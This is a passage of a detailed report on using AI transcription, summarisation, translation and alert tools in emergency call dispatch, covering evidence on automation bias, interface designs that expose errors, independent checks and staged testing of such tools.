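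The feedback dispatchers do receive is probably lopsided. They often learn that an alert was false during the call, when the caller mentions that the patient is talking. When they wrongly dismiss a true alert, they can find out only after the crew arrives, so alerts seem less reliable than they are. Missing feedback may also make summaries seem too reliable. If a summary leaves out the pills a patient swallowed, the hospital may discover them hours later, and nobody will think to tell the dispatcher about the omission.

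Discussion with colleagues could make up for some of this, but heavy workloads limit it. In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, a Norwegian interview study, dispatchers said they had little time for debriefings or for consulting a colleague or the on-call doctor. Their centres had to answer 90% of emergency calls within ten seconds, and the dispatchers felt pressure to keep calls short.

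### Evidence from telephone triage and ambulance work

Only a few studies have observed dispatchers or people in similar jobs using AI. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers gained little from the alerts. In the Swedish trial, staff usually followed the risk score, and did so almost as often when the screen marked its confidence as low. Showing staff the confidence level was therefore not enough to make them trust the score appropriately.

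*Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation* (Fotland, Berge and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian experiment with 22 nurses who answer an out-of-hours medical line. People trained to play callers phoned each nurse with the same 15 invented cases twice, five months apart. In the second round, the nurses used software that suggested eight questions at a time, chosen partly by comparison with similar calls, and built the written record from the answers. A rater who did not know which round a recording came from scored 320 pairs of calls.

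| Result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Overall medical quality, out of 10 | 6.83 | 7.16 |
| Overall communication quality, out of 10 | 7.06 | 6.97 |
| Optimal triage | 222 calls (69%) | 240 calls (75%) |
| Under-triage | 49 calls | 30 calls |
| Over-triage | 49 calls | 50 calls |

The gain in medical quality was statistically significant but small. Under-triage fell, which looks promising, but triage decisions overall did not change significantly (P = .30).

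The nurses became significantly worse at finding out where the patient was (P < .001). The software's pool of 1,200 questions contained none about location, and its form had no field for it. The instructions about location were the same in both rounds, so Fotland and colleagues suspect that the prompts drew the nurses' attention away from a task the prompts didn't cover. This resembles an error of omission, though nobody tested whether the nurses assumed that the list was complete. Such a side effect would be very serious for a dispatcher, who cannot send a crew without an address. The nurses also failed more often to make sure that callers had understood the advice and could follow it.

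The experiment had no control group, so some of the changes could have come from the nurses' five extra months of practice or their memory of the cases. The researchers had also trained the software on the same 15 cases, because they wanted to see how nurses would respond to suggestions that fitted the call. The suggestions would probably be worse on unfamiliar calls.

In the Chalmers study, Wallstén and colleagues built a tablet prototype to find out what ambulance clinicians thought of explanations. It displayed a triage colour, a confidence level on a five-point scale, the findings for and against a serious injury in order of influence, and any important measurements still missing. Seven clinicians thought aloud while trying it on two invented patients, one typical of over-triage and one of under-triage.

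All seven participants considered the explanations essential for trust. They felt more confident when the prediction matched their own view, and when it differed, they stopped to consider whether they had missed something. If they were torn between two triage levels, the prediction could decide which one they chose. Some trusted the model less because it seemed to use too few findings, although a related model had needed only five to seven for good accuracy.

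These are opinions about a prototype, and Wallstén and colleagues did not measure whether the clinicians triaged more accurately. The researchers had also told the clinicians that the software had passed clinical testing and certification. Greater confidence after agreement helps only when the shared answer is right, and a study of two cases and seven people could not show how often it would be. Ambulance clinicians can also examine the patient, whereas a dispatcher has to rely on the caller.

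### Evidence borrowed from other medical work

The clearest figures on automation bias come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

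| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes more direct evidence of harm, a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below its unaided level. The review also reports that correct advice made a right decision ten times as probable. That is impossible if the unaided probability was above 10%, so the figure probably refers to odds.

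More recent experiments complicate the idea that experience protects people. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which tested pathologists working with AI, found that more experienced professionals relied less on the software, but warns that they may also underuse accurate advice. Of the two rates above, experience may therefore improve overruling but worsen reliance. Participants who relied more on the software also tended to be more confident in their decisions, so a dispatcher's confidence is a doubtful guide to when checking is unnecessary.

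*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that withholding doubtful outputs increases false negatives. This may be because clinicians take a missing output as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Bad advice from people can do the same damage. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as AI advice. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy under either label. Reminding dispatchers that a summary came from a machine may therefore do little by itself.

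None of these experiments involved emergency calls. A radiologist can look at an image again, but a dispatcher can't recheck a caller's words unless somebody replays them. The mammography software also began with ten correct answers in a row, as a good transcription tool would, unlike an alert that is usually false. The results are therefore more useful as a warning about transcripts, translations and summaries than about cardiac arrest alerts. *Nurse-Led Telephone Triage in Contemporary Healthcare* similarly cautions that emergency department research may not apply to telephone triage.

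*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is a closer match. In this randomised study, doctors received suggestions while still questioning a simulated patient. It also found a sign of over-reliance, but a family doctor's consultation is much less hurried than a 911 call.

### The dispute over explanations

Those who favour explanations argue that people need to know the reasons for an output in order to contest it. Amann and colleagues apply this argument to the Copenhagen tool. Without a reason, they argue, a dispatcher who disagrees with an alert can only obey or ignore it, so the software drives the decision instead of supporting it. With a reason, the dispatcher might notice that they had missed an important phrase, or that the alert was based on something trivial.

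They suggest highlighting the words that influenced the alert most, using a program such as LIME. It works as follows.

1. It makes many copies of the transcript with different words removed.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the probability.
3. It fits a simple weighted sum that predicts how the probability changes when each word is missing.
4. It highlights the words with the largest weights.

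In an invented example, the model gives a 40% chance of cardiac arrest. Removing "snoring" lowers this to 8%, while removing "kitchen" leaves it at 39%, so the screen highlights "snoring". LIME only requires running the model, so it can be used on a supplier's closed product. However, LIME approximates the model with a weighted sum, which can misrepresent what the model did on a particular call.

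*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in incorrect recommendations. Amann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people using an easily understood model were less likely to notice its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to process. A language model's explanation of its own answer is even less reliable, because it may not reflect how the model reached that answer.

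The sceptics think proven accuracy matters more than explanation. Clinicians routinely use information from trustworthy sources without knowing exactly how it was produced, and a good trial shows how often a tool is right. This is a sound reason to demand trials, but dispatchers can't use an average to identify which of today's alerts are false. Amann and colleagues also see a circular problem. A trial can show that a tool benefits patients only if staff act on its outputs, but without an explanation, staff have little reason to act on them until the trial has shown a benefit.

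Some researchers reject both positions and want only models simple enough to read directly, because an explanation added afterwards may be wrong. This approach is realistic for a score based on a few findings, such as the Chalmers injury model, but not for transcribing speech.

Much of the disagreement arises because some explanations are harder to check than others. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A dispatcher can easily check a highlighted "snoring" by asking the caller to describe the noise. A paragraph of reasons for a lower priority is harder to check, because the dispatcher would have to read it while listening and then assess the whole call anyway.

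Neither of the two live dispatch trials compared outputs with and without reasons, so the case for explanations in dispatch rests on argument, seven clinicians' opinions and findings from other work. A fair trial would have to include wrong outputs and measure how often dispatchers follow right alerts and how often they follow wrong ones. If an explanation makes them follow both equally often, it has made the tool more persuasive without helping them tell right alerts from wrong ones.

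Amann and colleagues also go too far when they claim that a dispatcher can only obey or ignore an unexplained alert. By their own account, the protocol required dispatchers to ask again about consciousness and breathing. The caller's answer is new evidence about the patient, and the dispatcher can get it without knowing why the alert appeared.

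## Interface designs that expose errors before a dispatcher acts

A dispatcher who doubts an AI tool's output can ask the caller again, but a fluent transcript or summary gives little reason for doubt. Changes to the interface can give the dispatcher a reason to check. Researchers have mostly tested such changes on students, doctors and volunteers doing less hectic work, so the results show how people react to a design but not how many emergency calls it would improve.

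### Linking a summary to the caller's words

A linked summary is meant to expose details the AI added and qualifiers it dropped. The software splits the summary into short statements and links each one to the words in the call that it came from. If a dispatcher selects "Male armed with knife", for example, the screen shows "He had a knife last week. I can't see if he's got anything now", with a button that plays that part of the audio. If the software finds no matching words, it labels the statement "no source".

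Reading the linked words probably takes two or three seconds. Playing the audio takes longer and competes with the caller's voice, so during a call the audio is more useful to a supervisor or a second dispatcher.

*HoT* (2025) tested a related idea on arithmetic and reading problems. A language model highlighted the facts in each question that its answer relied on, and 63 students each judged whether ten answers were right. The highlights made the students faster but also tended to make them believe the answer was correct. A link could likewise make a wrong summary more convincing to a dispatcher who sees that a source exists and never opens it. Showing the caller's words beside the few most important lines of the summary, without a click, would reduce that risk but fill more of the screen.

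Links from the summary to the transcript don't reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no summary line to select. The software could highlight the parts of the transcript that no summary line uses, so that an omitted statement such as "she took some pills" stands out.

In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews swayed people most when they read the summaries first. People who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion. Dispatch is very different from shopping, but the finding suggests that a summary will influence a crew more than it influences the dispatcher who heard the call. The crew should therefore receive the caller's exact words about a weapon or a patient's breathing along with the summary.

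### Marking uncertain words

Many speech recognisers give each word a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software can underline words that score below a chosen cut-off to flag possible errors, such as "Elder" for "Alder".

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested the confidence scores of nine speech recognisers on 90 English recordings. Depending on the recogniser, flagging words below a cut-off score caught 36% to 64% of the errors, and only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong. At Whisper's average rates, software would underline about 45 words in a transcript with 40 wrong words. Of the underlined words, 22 would be wrong, and the other 18 errors would be left unmarked. These results are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each transcript after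 they knew where the errors were. They also excluded 7,489 words that the recognisers had dropped, since a missing word, such as a dropped "not", has no score and can't be underlined.

The researchers then asked 36 German speakers to correct transcripts while listening to the audio once. Participants removed 47% of the errors with no underlining, 48% with a moderate amount and 45% with a lot. With moderate underlining, they were more likely to correct an underlined error than one that wasn't underlined, so the underlining may have shifted their attention without improving the overall result. Of the 16 people who commented on the underlining, ten found it irritating and seven eventually ignored it.

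Unlike these participants, a dispatcher can ask the caller to repeat a word. The crew's destination also depends on very few words in the call. Marking only those words, such as street names and house numbers, would produce far fewer distractions, though Kuhn and colleagues did not test this.

Disagreement between transcripts can also reveal doubtful words. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a transcription system for lectures and interviews, compares Whisper's own confidence scores with disagreement between Whisper and a second recogniser, and with disagreement between Whisper's transcripts of the original audio and a stretched copy. Disagreement can expose a word that one model gave a high confidence score, but not an error that both transcripts share. A second transcription also takes more computing time.

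A designer must then decide how much to underline. Participants in *U-Lens* (2026), which studied long answers from language models, hesitated over how narrowly or broadly to mark an uncertain passage. In an address, underlining only "Elder" shows the dispatcher what to ask about. Underlining the whole address could suggest that the house number is doubtful too.

### Letting a field stay empty

Adding "not stated" and "unclear" to a yes/no weapon field gives a language model a truthful option when the caller hasn't given a clear answer. Requiring a quotation from the call for every "yes" or "no" makes guesses easier to spot. The quotation must be long enough to keep its meaning, because "a knife" alone would leave out that the caller was talking about last week.

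When a field is empty, the dispatcher has to ask a question, which takes perhaps five seconds, but only about something they did not already know. The form should show only the few fields that matter for the type of call, because dispatchers will soon stop noticing "weapon: not stated" if it appears on every noise complaint.

A filled address field can also make an unchecked address look verified. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes software that plays callers for trainees at Nashville's emergency centre. One trainee heard "123 Main Street" and moved on without checking the spelling or cross-street, then reported a system error when the software gave no credit for verifying the address. The trainee believed that asking for an address was the same as verifying it. Software that types the address into CAD could encourage this mistake, so the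 field should show whether the address has been "heard" or "confirmed".

### Translating a message back

Back-translation helps someone check a translation into a language they can't read. Suppose a dispatcher types "Is he breathing normally?" and the software translates it into Nepali, then translates the Nepali back into English and shows "Is he breathing?" The dispatcher can see that the Nepali may have lost "normally", which matters because a dying patient may still gasp.

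In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish whether 20 translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share. Ten of the 20 were safe. Each participant decided first without help and then again with one of four kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Correct decisions with feedback | Right decisions changed to wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
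| Errors highlighted in the Spanish text | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| A language model's comments on quality | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Question-and-answer table | 76.5% | 7.8% |

Software made the table by writing questions about the English original, then answering them once from the original and once from the back-translation. Different answers pointed to a possible error. The highlights did not significantly improve decisions, perhaps because they marked words the participants could not read. Even with the table, nearly a quarter of decisions were wrong, and participants generally judged good translations more accurately than bad ones.

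*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared back-translation with an automatic quality rating in an experiment where 65 doctors judged hospital instructions machine-translated into Chinese. Back-translation was better at exposing dangerous errors. For one faulty antibiotic instruction, 94% of doctors who saw the back-translation withheld it, against 53% of those who saw the rating. But only the rating improved the doctors' overall score, which combined accuracy with confidence, and it worked better than back-translation when the translation was adequate. Back-translation may have made the doctors warier of all the translations, because the second translation adds errors of its own. It can also hide an error by turning a wrong Nepali sentence back into correct English.

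Back-translation suits messages going out to the caller. Ki and colleagues point out that it would not suit people who read only the translated side. A dispatcher is in that position when a Nepali message arrives in English. The caller would have to check the translation instead, by reading a Nepali back-translation of the English.

To check a message by back-translation, the dispatcher has to wait for it to be translated back into their own language and then read the result. But much of what dispatchers tell callers is scripted, so a centre can have professionals translate instructions such as those for chest compressions in advance and use back-translation only for sentences typed during the call.

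### Alerts that suggest a question

The Copenhagen cardiac arrest alert gave dispatchers a conclusion without its basis. A more useful alert, with invented details, might read: "Possible cardiac arrest. About 1 in 5 of these alerts is true. Caller said: 'strange snoring noise'. Ask: 'Is he breathing normally?'" This design targets both too little trust in the alert and too much. The question gives a sceptical dispatcher a check that takes about five seconds, and it gives a trusting one a reason to check at all.

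The alert should also show who said the words, since the dispatcher's own questions can help trigger it. It is not yet proven that giving such reasons improves trust in dispatch.

*Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) describes software that handles speech recognition errors in a similar way. A detector flags words that the recogniser probably got wrong, the software diagnoses a likely cause, and a language model writes a question for the speaker. The researchers used automatic measures and did not ask people whether the questions seemed natural. The training data came from financial speech and accented English with simulated distortions, so the system's performance on frightened callers is unknown. It may also miss errors the detector does not flag.

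The timing of a prompt matters as much as its wording. An alert for cardiac arrest should appear at once, because a delay could postpone chest compressions. It should disappear if the dispatcher has already recorded an arrest. A prompt about a car's colour can wait until the caller finishes speaking. Suggested questions should never push the address off the screen, because Norwegian nurses became worse at establishing a patient's location when software prompted them about other things.

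### Recording the dispatcher's judgement first

In a decide-first design, the dispatcher enters a priority before the software reveals its own. This is meant to reduce automation bias, because the dispatcher forms a view before the suggestion can influence it. If the two priorities differ, the software can show both with the relevant words from the call.

The evidence is mixed on whether people should see AI advice before or after making their own assessment. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians who saw an AI opinion before working on a case scored 85%, those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant overall, but clinicians who saw the AI opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps. The AI scored 87% alone, so the advice they saw was mostly good.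 The result could easily reverse for an alert that is wrong four times in five.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives a reason to record the dispatcher's confidence as well. Its exploratory analysis covers 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the person's answer had differed from the AI's. Participants with the lowest confidence in their own answer switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time, and those with the highest confidence switched 35.9% of the time. An unsure dispatcher may therefore readily switch to the AI's answer even after deciding first. The analysis does not show that the confident participants were right to keep their answers.

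For an ordinary priority decision, having dispatchers decide before they see the tool's suggestion adds almost no work, because they must enter a priority anyway. It also gives the centre a record of what staff would have done without the tool. It is a poor design for cardiac arrest alerts, because an alert held back until the dispatcher has decided cannot speed up the decision.

### Abstention

Abstention means a tool withholds its output and refers the matter to a person. In an invented example, software transcribes 1,000 addresses and gets 100 wrong. It sends the 200 transcriptions with the lowest confidence scores to a person for review, including 70 of the wrong ones.

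| | Addresses | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All addresses | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Sent for review | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| Accepted without review | 800 | 30 | 3.75% |

If the reviewer corrects all 70, abstention has removed most of the errors at the cost of checking 130 addresses that were already right.

The software gave the 30 remaining errors relatively high confidence scores, so reviewing another 100 addresses might catch only a few of them. A recogniser's score partly reflects how predictable a word is, so a common street name that replaces a rare one can score well, as can the later words of an invented phrase. Abstention removes only errors with low scores, so it misses hallucinations that score well.

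The example also assumes that a centre can pick the 200 addresses with the lowest confidence scores from a finished set. Calls arrive one at a time, so the centre has to set a cut-off in advance, and the right cut-off depends on the product and the audio. In Kuhn and colleagues' test, the best average cut-off ranged from 0.55 for AssemblyAI to 0.94 for Google, and the best cut-off also varied between transcripts from the same recogniser.

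A centre needs to calibrate the software's confidence scores on its own calls, which reflect its local street names, telephone lines and accents. Staff can establish the correct address for several hundred past calls, group the software's addresses by score, and count how many were right in each group. If only 70% of addresses scored at about 0.9 are correct, a cut-off of 0.8 will accept too many errors. Staff should repeat the count for callers with different first languages, because scores that are well calibrated on average can still be too high for one group.

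People also respond differently to a tool's advice when it sometimes gives none. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave participants AI advice on either all or only some of their personal finance decisions. Like most dispatchers, the participants never learned whether a decision had been right. Abstention made people who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the advice they did receive, and tended to make others less likely to accept it.

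The researchers say the experts responded this way because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement. The advice in their experiment was always appropriate, so accepting more of it did no harm. An experienced dispatcher who comes to trust the remaining 800 addresses more will also be more likely to accept the 30 wrong ones.

### TRIDENT: low confidence as a reason to hurry

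Most abstention systems treat low confidence as a reason for review. In *TRIDENT*, Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan (2025) propose using it to help decide which caller a dispatcher should speak to first. They designed their system for Caribbean emergency services during hurricanes and other surges, when every dispatcher is busy and an automated message asks waiting callers to describe what is wrong.

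They reason that a frightened speaker may shift from standard English towards Creole, which speech recognisers transcribe badly. In earlier research they cite, Whisper Large had a word error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois, while a smaller version reached 30% after further training. A poor transcript combined with a distressed voice may therefore indicate a real crisis.

TRIDENT produces three signals:

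- **Transcription confidence** comes from a version of Whisper trained further on about 28,000 clips of Caribbean broadcasts. A score of 0.7 or more counts as high.
- **Content** is a score from 0 to 100, based on a language model's classification of the hazard, the threat to life and the people affected. A score of 50 or more counts as high.
- **Vocal distress** combines pitch (P), variation in pitch (V), loudness (E) and tiny irregularities in the voice (J): D = 0.30P + 0.35V + 0.20E + 0.15J. A score above 0.5 counts as high.

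| Confidence | Content | Distress | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Immediate |
| High | High | Low | Elevated |
| High | Low | High | Moderate |
| High | Low | Low | Routine |
| Low | High | High | Immediate |
| Low | High | Low | Elevated |
| Low | Low | High | Immediate |
| Low | Low | Low | Routine, with a check of the audio |

The dispatcher sees the confidence level, the extracted facts with uncertain ones marked, and a button to play the audio. The dispatcher still decides the medical priority. When confidence is below 0.4, the software extracts very little and requests immediate human review.

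The design could send some urgent calls to the routine queue. A woman whispering while an intruder is in her home could produce an unusable transcript, little recognisable content and a low distress score, because a whisper is quiet and has no normal pitch. The table would put her call in the routine queue, though the audio check or the rule for very low confidence might prevent this. The content cut-off also looks too high. In one of the researchers' examples, a spreading house fire scores exactly 50, including ten points for spreading. A calm, clear report of the same fire before it spread would score 40 and wait in the routine queue.

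The confidence score has another weakness. TRIDENT takes the exponential of the average log-probability of the tokens, which can bury one bad word. Suppose a sentence has 11 tokens, ten with a probability of 0.98 and a street name with only 0.05:

confidence = exp{[10 × ln(0.98) + ln(0.05)] ÷ 11} ≈ 0.75

The sentence passes the 0.7 cut-off although the street name is almost certainly unreliable. A dispatcher needs a separate score for the address.

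Galbraith and colleagues present TRIDENT as an architecture. They have not tested the whole system on real emergency calls or compared its queue with dispatchers' judgements. They took their distress cut-offs from earlier research, and they cite a study in which emotion recognition was 63% accurate on laboratory recordings but 45.6% on emergency calls. Processing takes 45 to 60 seconds on the small computer they chose, or about 12 seconds for callers with extreme distress scores. That delay is tolerable for callers already in a queue, but too long to help a dispatcher during a conversation.

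### Auto311: low confidence as a reason to ask

*Auto311* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a voice agent built from 11,796 recordings of non-emergency calls in Nashville. The agent uses confidence to choose what to say next.

1. Whisper transcribes the caller's words.
2. Rules look for signs of urgency or repeated requests for a person, and transfer the call if they find any.
3. One model predicts the type of incident, and another fills in a report by quoting the caller.
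4. The software repeats each prediction with different parts of the neural network switched off at random. If the answers agree, it treats the prediction as confident.
5. If it is unsure of a detail, it asks for clarification up to three times, then transfers the call. Otherwise, the fields that are still empty determine the next question.

Asking again suits these calls because 72% of callers volunteered more than the dispatcher asked for and 38% of calls involved several incident types. A caller might report an illegally parked car, then notice that it is rusted and abandoned, and the software can revise the report as the description changes.

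On recorded calls, the software identified incident types with an average F1 score of 92.5%, a measure that balances missed cases against false ones. The details it extracted scored 0.93 for agreement with the correct answers, falling to 0.86 on newer calls. Confidence checks raised the score for locations from 0.90 to 0.96. Reports that a minor crash was blocking traffic were right 67% of the time without the checks and 89% with them. Those percentages match 8 correct out of 12 and 8 out of 9, so the test may have been very small.

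Step 4 measures whether the software reads the same transcript consistently. If Whisper has wrongly written "Elder Street", the software can quote "Elder Street" every time and report high confidence. Quoting protects against details the report-writing model might add, but not against errors in the transcript.

Chen and colleagues built their test conversations from pieces of recorded calls, because a recorded caller cannot answer a new question. They left live use to future work, so their results do not show how callers would react to three requests for clarification. In Nashville, 190 staff used the later training software that Chen and Ma describe over six months, but that software had no access to live calls.

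### Extra prompts and urgent calls

Every prompt draws the dispatcher's attention away from the caller, and many prompts are unnecessary. If a dispatcher spent five seconds asking about each of the 45 underlined words in the Whisper example, the questions would take nearly four minutes. That delay rules out marking everything, but not checking the few facts that determine the response.

A check saves time on average when *p* × *D* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that it catches an error, *D* is the delay the error would cause, and *c* is the time the check takes. In the San Francisco street name study, errors on names spoken by people who knew only English led to places an average of 1.26 miles away. That is about 150 seconds of driving at 30 miles an hour, so a five-second question saves time on average if it has more than a 1 in 30 chance (about 3.3%) of catching such an error.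 The 3.75% error rate that remains after abstention is higher, so dispatchers should confirm even the addresses the software accepts, for example by reading them back.

Many checks need not delay the crew at all, because it can start moving while the dispatcher continues the call.

| Check | When to do it |
|---|---|
| Confirm the address | Before sending, or while a crew heads for the right district |
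| Ask whether the patient is breathing normally | Immediately, because instructions to the caller depend on it |
| Ask about weapons if the field says "not stated" | After sending, but before the crew approaches |
| Compare the summary with the caller's words | After sending, starting with the lines that affect the crew's safety |
| Back-translate a newly typed instruction | Before the caller receives it, unless waiting is more dangerous |
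| Fill in a vehicle's colour or the caller's full name | After sending, unless responders need it to find someone |

Checking information after sending it works only if corrections reach the crew. When the dispatcher changes "armed with knife" to "knife seen last week", the software should highlight the change on the crew's screen, and the dispatcher should repeat the correction over the radio.

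## Checking tools and their outputs in an emergency centre

A check on an AI tool's output works only if it uses evidence the tool did not produce. During a call, that evidence comes mostly from the caller and the phone network. To judge the tool itself, a centre has to compare the tool's outputs with what happened, before buying it and for as long as staff use it.

### Checks during the call

Reading the address back takes about five seconds and checks it with the caller, who usually knows where the emergency is. A yes-or-no question is a weak check. If the dispatcher says "412 Elder Street?" over a poor line, a caller on Alder Street may hear "Alder" and agree. Nashville's training, as Chen and Ma describe it, uses stronger methods: confirming the spelling, checking the cross-streets, and comparing the answer with map data.

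The phone's reported location can help check an address because it does not depend on anyone's speech. A position accurate to 300 metres would reveal an error as large as the average one in the San Francisco street name test, but not a mix-up between neighbouring streets. The phone's location will also differ from a correct address when someone calls about a parent in another town, so a mismatch is a reason to ask the caller again, not to overwrite the address automatically.

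The dispatcher should ask what the caller can see now when checking breathing, weapons and the number of people injured. Questions such as "What is his chest doing?" and "What is in his hands?" elicit new observations that don't depend on what the software has written. These questions cannot correct the caller's own mistakes, such as taking gasps for breathing.

| Check | Independent of the tool? | What can still get through |
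|---|---|---|
| The caller spells the street or names a cross-street | Yes, unless software is translating | The caller is lost or mistaken |
| Phone's reported location | Yes | Neighbouring streets, or a caller who is elsewhere |
| A person replays the audio | Yes | Words that nobody can make out |
| Map lookup of the transcribed address | Partly | A wrong name that matches a real street |
| Comparison of the summary with the transcript | Only for errors the summary added | Anything the speech recogniser misheard |
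| A second language model reads the transcript | No, for transcription errors | A mishearing that makes sense |

Checking an output against separate evidence catches far more errors than having a second model read the output alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software records the wrong address on 4% of calls. A check that uses separate evidence and misses one error in five reduces this to 0.8%. A second model that reads only "412 Elder Street" has no evidence that the caller said "Alder", so most of the 4% will remain.

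Translation weakens the read-back, because the question and the answer both pass through the same software. The phone's location is then worth more.

Machine-written text in CAD should be labelled "unverified" until a person confirms it. Each field needs its own label, since a dispatcher may have confirmed the address but not the weapon. The label also has to appear on the crew's screen, and opening the record should not remove it. NASEMSO, which represents the state officials who oversee American ambulance services, sets a stricter rule in *Artificial Intelligence Use In EMS* (2025). It requires a person to review any field that generative AI has filled before submitting the report. A paramedic can do that after the patient reaches hospital, but a dispatcher often has to send the crew before finishing the review, so the label has to show the crew which details are still unchecked.

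### Introducing a tool in four stages

Ramos argues for phased adoption because it lets a centre find problems before they can cause a major failure. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, also recommends pilots. It cites Denver's STAR programme, which sends behavioural health professionals and paramedics to people in distress. The programme first ran Corti's software on past calls to find ones STAR could have taken, and planned to use the software on live calls only if it worked.

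The order below extends the same idea. The stopping conditions are examples, and each centre would have to choose its own.

| Stage | What the centre does | Example of a reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Local recordings | Runs the tool on past calls with known answers | More than 5% of addresses are wrong in any language group |
| Silent trial | Runs it on live calls but hides the outputs from staff | It finds almost no emergencies that staff missed, or is often offline |
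| Limited use | Shows outputs to trained staff on one shift or for one type of call | Dispatch becomes slower, or an output sends a crew to the wrong place |
| Wider use | Extends it to other shifts and keeps checking a sample | Errors rise above the level in the trial |

The centre should write these conditions down before each stage begins, because managers will find reasons to excuse a bad result once the centre has paid for a product and trained people to use it.

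The first stage also shows whether the supplier's documents match the centre's own experience. The centre should ask the supplier for error rates on real emergency calls, the languages and audio conditions tested, the model's version number, and a record of outages. A supplier that keeps its model secret can still let the centre test the product on the centre's own recordings and keep the results.

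The hard part of a silent trial is establishing the right answers. Staff can check addresses against the place where the crew found the patient, but they need hospital or registry records to confirm cardiac arrests. To check a summary, a reviewer should listen to the recording and list the important facts before reading the summary, because a fluent summary can influence what the reviewer listens for.

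Silent trials take longer when the emergency is rare. If 0.66% of calls concern cardiac arrests, as in the Copenhagen trial, a centre needs about 15,000 calls to collect 100 arrests. A tool that detected 85 of them could have a true sensitivity between about 77% and 91%. Copenhagen would receive 15,000 calls in six weeks, but a centre with 10,000 calls a year would need 18 months, so small centres should pool their results.

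Hiding the outputs also creates an ethical problem. The software may flag a cardiac arrest that the dispatcher has missed, but if reviewers only look at the results a month later, nobody will know while help could still make a difference. A centre could have a supervisor watch the hidden alerts and step in, but this changes the response it is trying to measure. Before the trial starts, the centre should decide whether stepping in matters more than measuring the response unchanged.

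A silent trial can't show how staff will react to the outputs, so a stage of limited use is also necessary. The Copenhagen alerts, for example, were fairly sensitive but made little difference. The fairest comparison is to show staff the output on randomly chosen calls and hide it on the rest.

### What 300 calls without an error can prove

A supplier may report that a tool made no serious error in a trial of 300 calls. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true error rate is *p* and calls are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* calls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

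(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 calls, the limit is 1%. A tool that made a serious error on one call in 100 would still have about a 5% chance of making none in the trial.

| Calls with no serious error | Upper limit on the true rate | Errors in 100,000 calls at that limit |
|---|---|---|
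| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or even zero, but the trial has not shown this. A single serious error in the 300 calls would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, 300 clean calls count as only 150, and the limit is 2%. It also assumes that the trial calls are a random sample of the calls the tool will handle. Three hundred quiet weekday calls are a poor guide to the tool's error rate on a Saturday night, when there is more noise and more callers are drunk. Deliberately adding difficult calls is a good way to find faults, but the centre should report their error rate separately.

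### Languages, accents and updates

An average error rate can hide much worse results for one group of callers. In a hypothetical trial, 900 callers speak English as their main language and 100 do not. The software gets 2% of the first group's addresses wrong and 20% of the second's. The overall error rate is 3.8%, which would pass a 5% limit.

The rule of three also gives a much higher upper limit on the error rate for small groups. If 15 of the 300 callers in an error-free trial spoke Nepali, the true error rate for Nepali speakers could still be as high as 18%. A centre should therefore collect extra calls from the groups it is most worried about, and apply its stopping conditions to each group.

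A centre can use interpreter bills to find calls from people who needed another language, but the bills don't cover callers who managed in accented English, whose speech the recogniser may transcribe worst. Reviewers can note an accent when they listen to a recording. Their labels will be crude, but they are better than having no breakdown by accent.

The results apply only to the version the centre tested. When a supplier replaces the speech model, errors can become rarer, as they apparently did when Whisper changed in late 2023, or affect different words. The centre should keep several hundred past calls with established answers and run each new version on them before it goes live. Reviewers can start with the calls where the old and new outputs differ. If 40 of 500 differ, listening to those 40 will show whether the update is an improvement, although errors that both versions share will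 remain.

This only works if the contract requires the supplier to announce updates and lets the centre delay or reverse them. The supplier should not have the test recordings, because it could tune the product to them.

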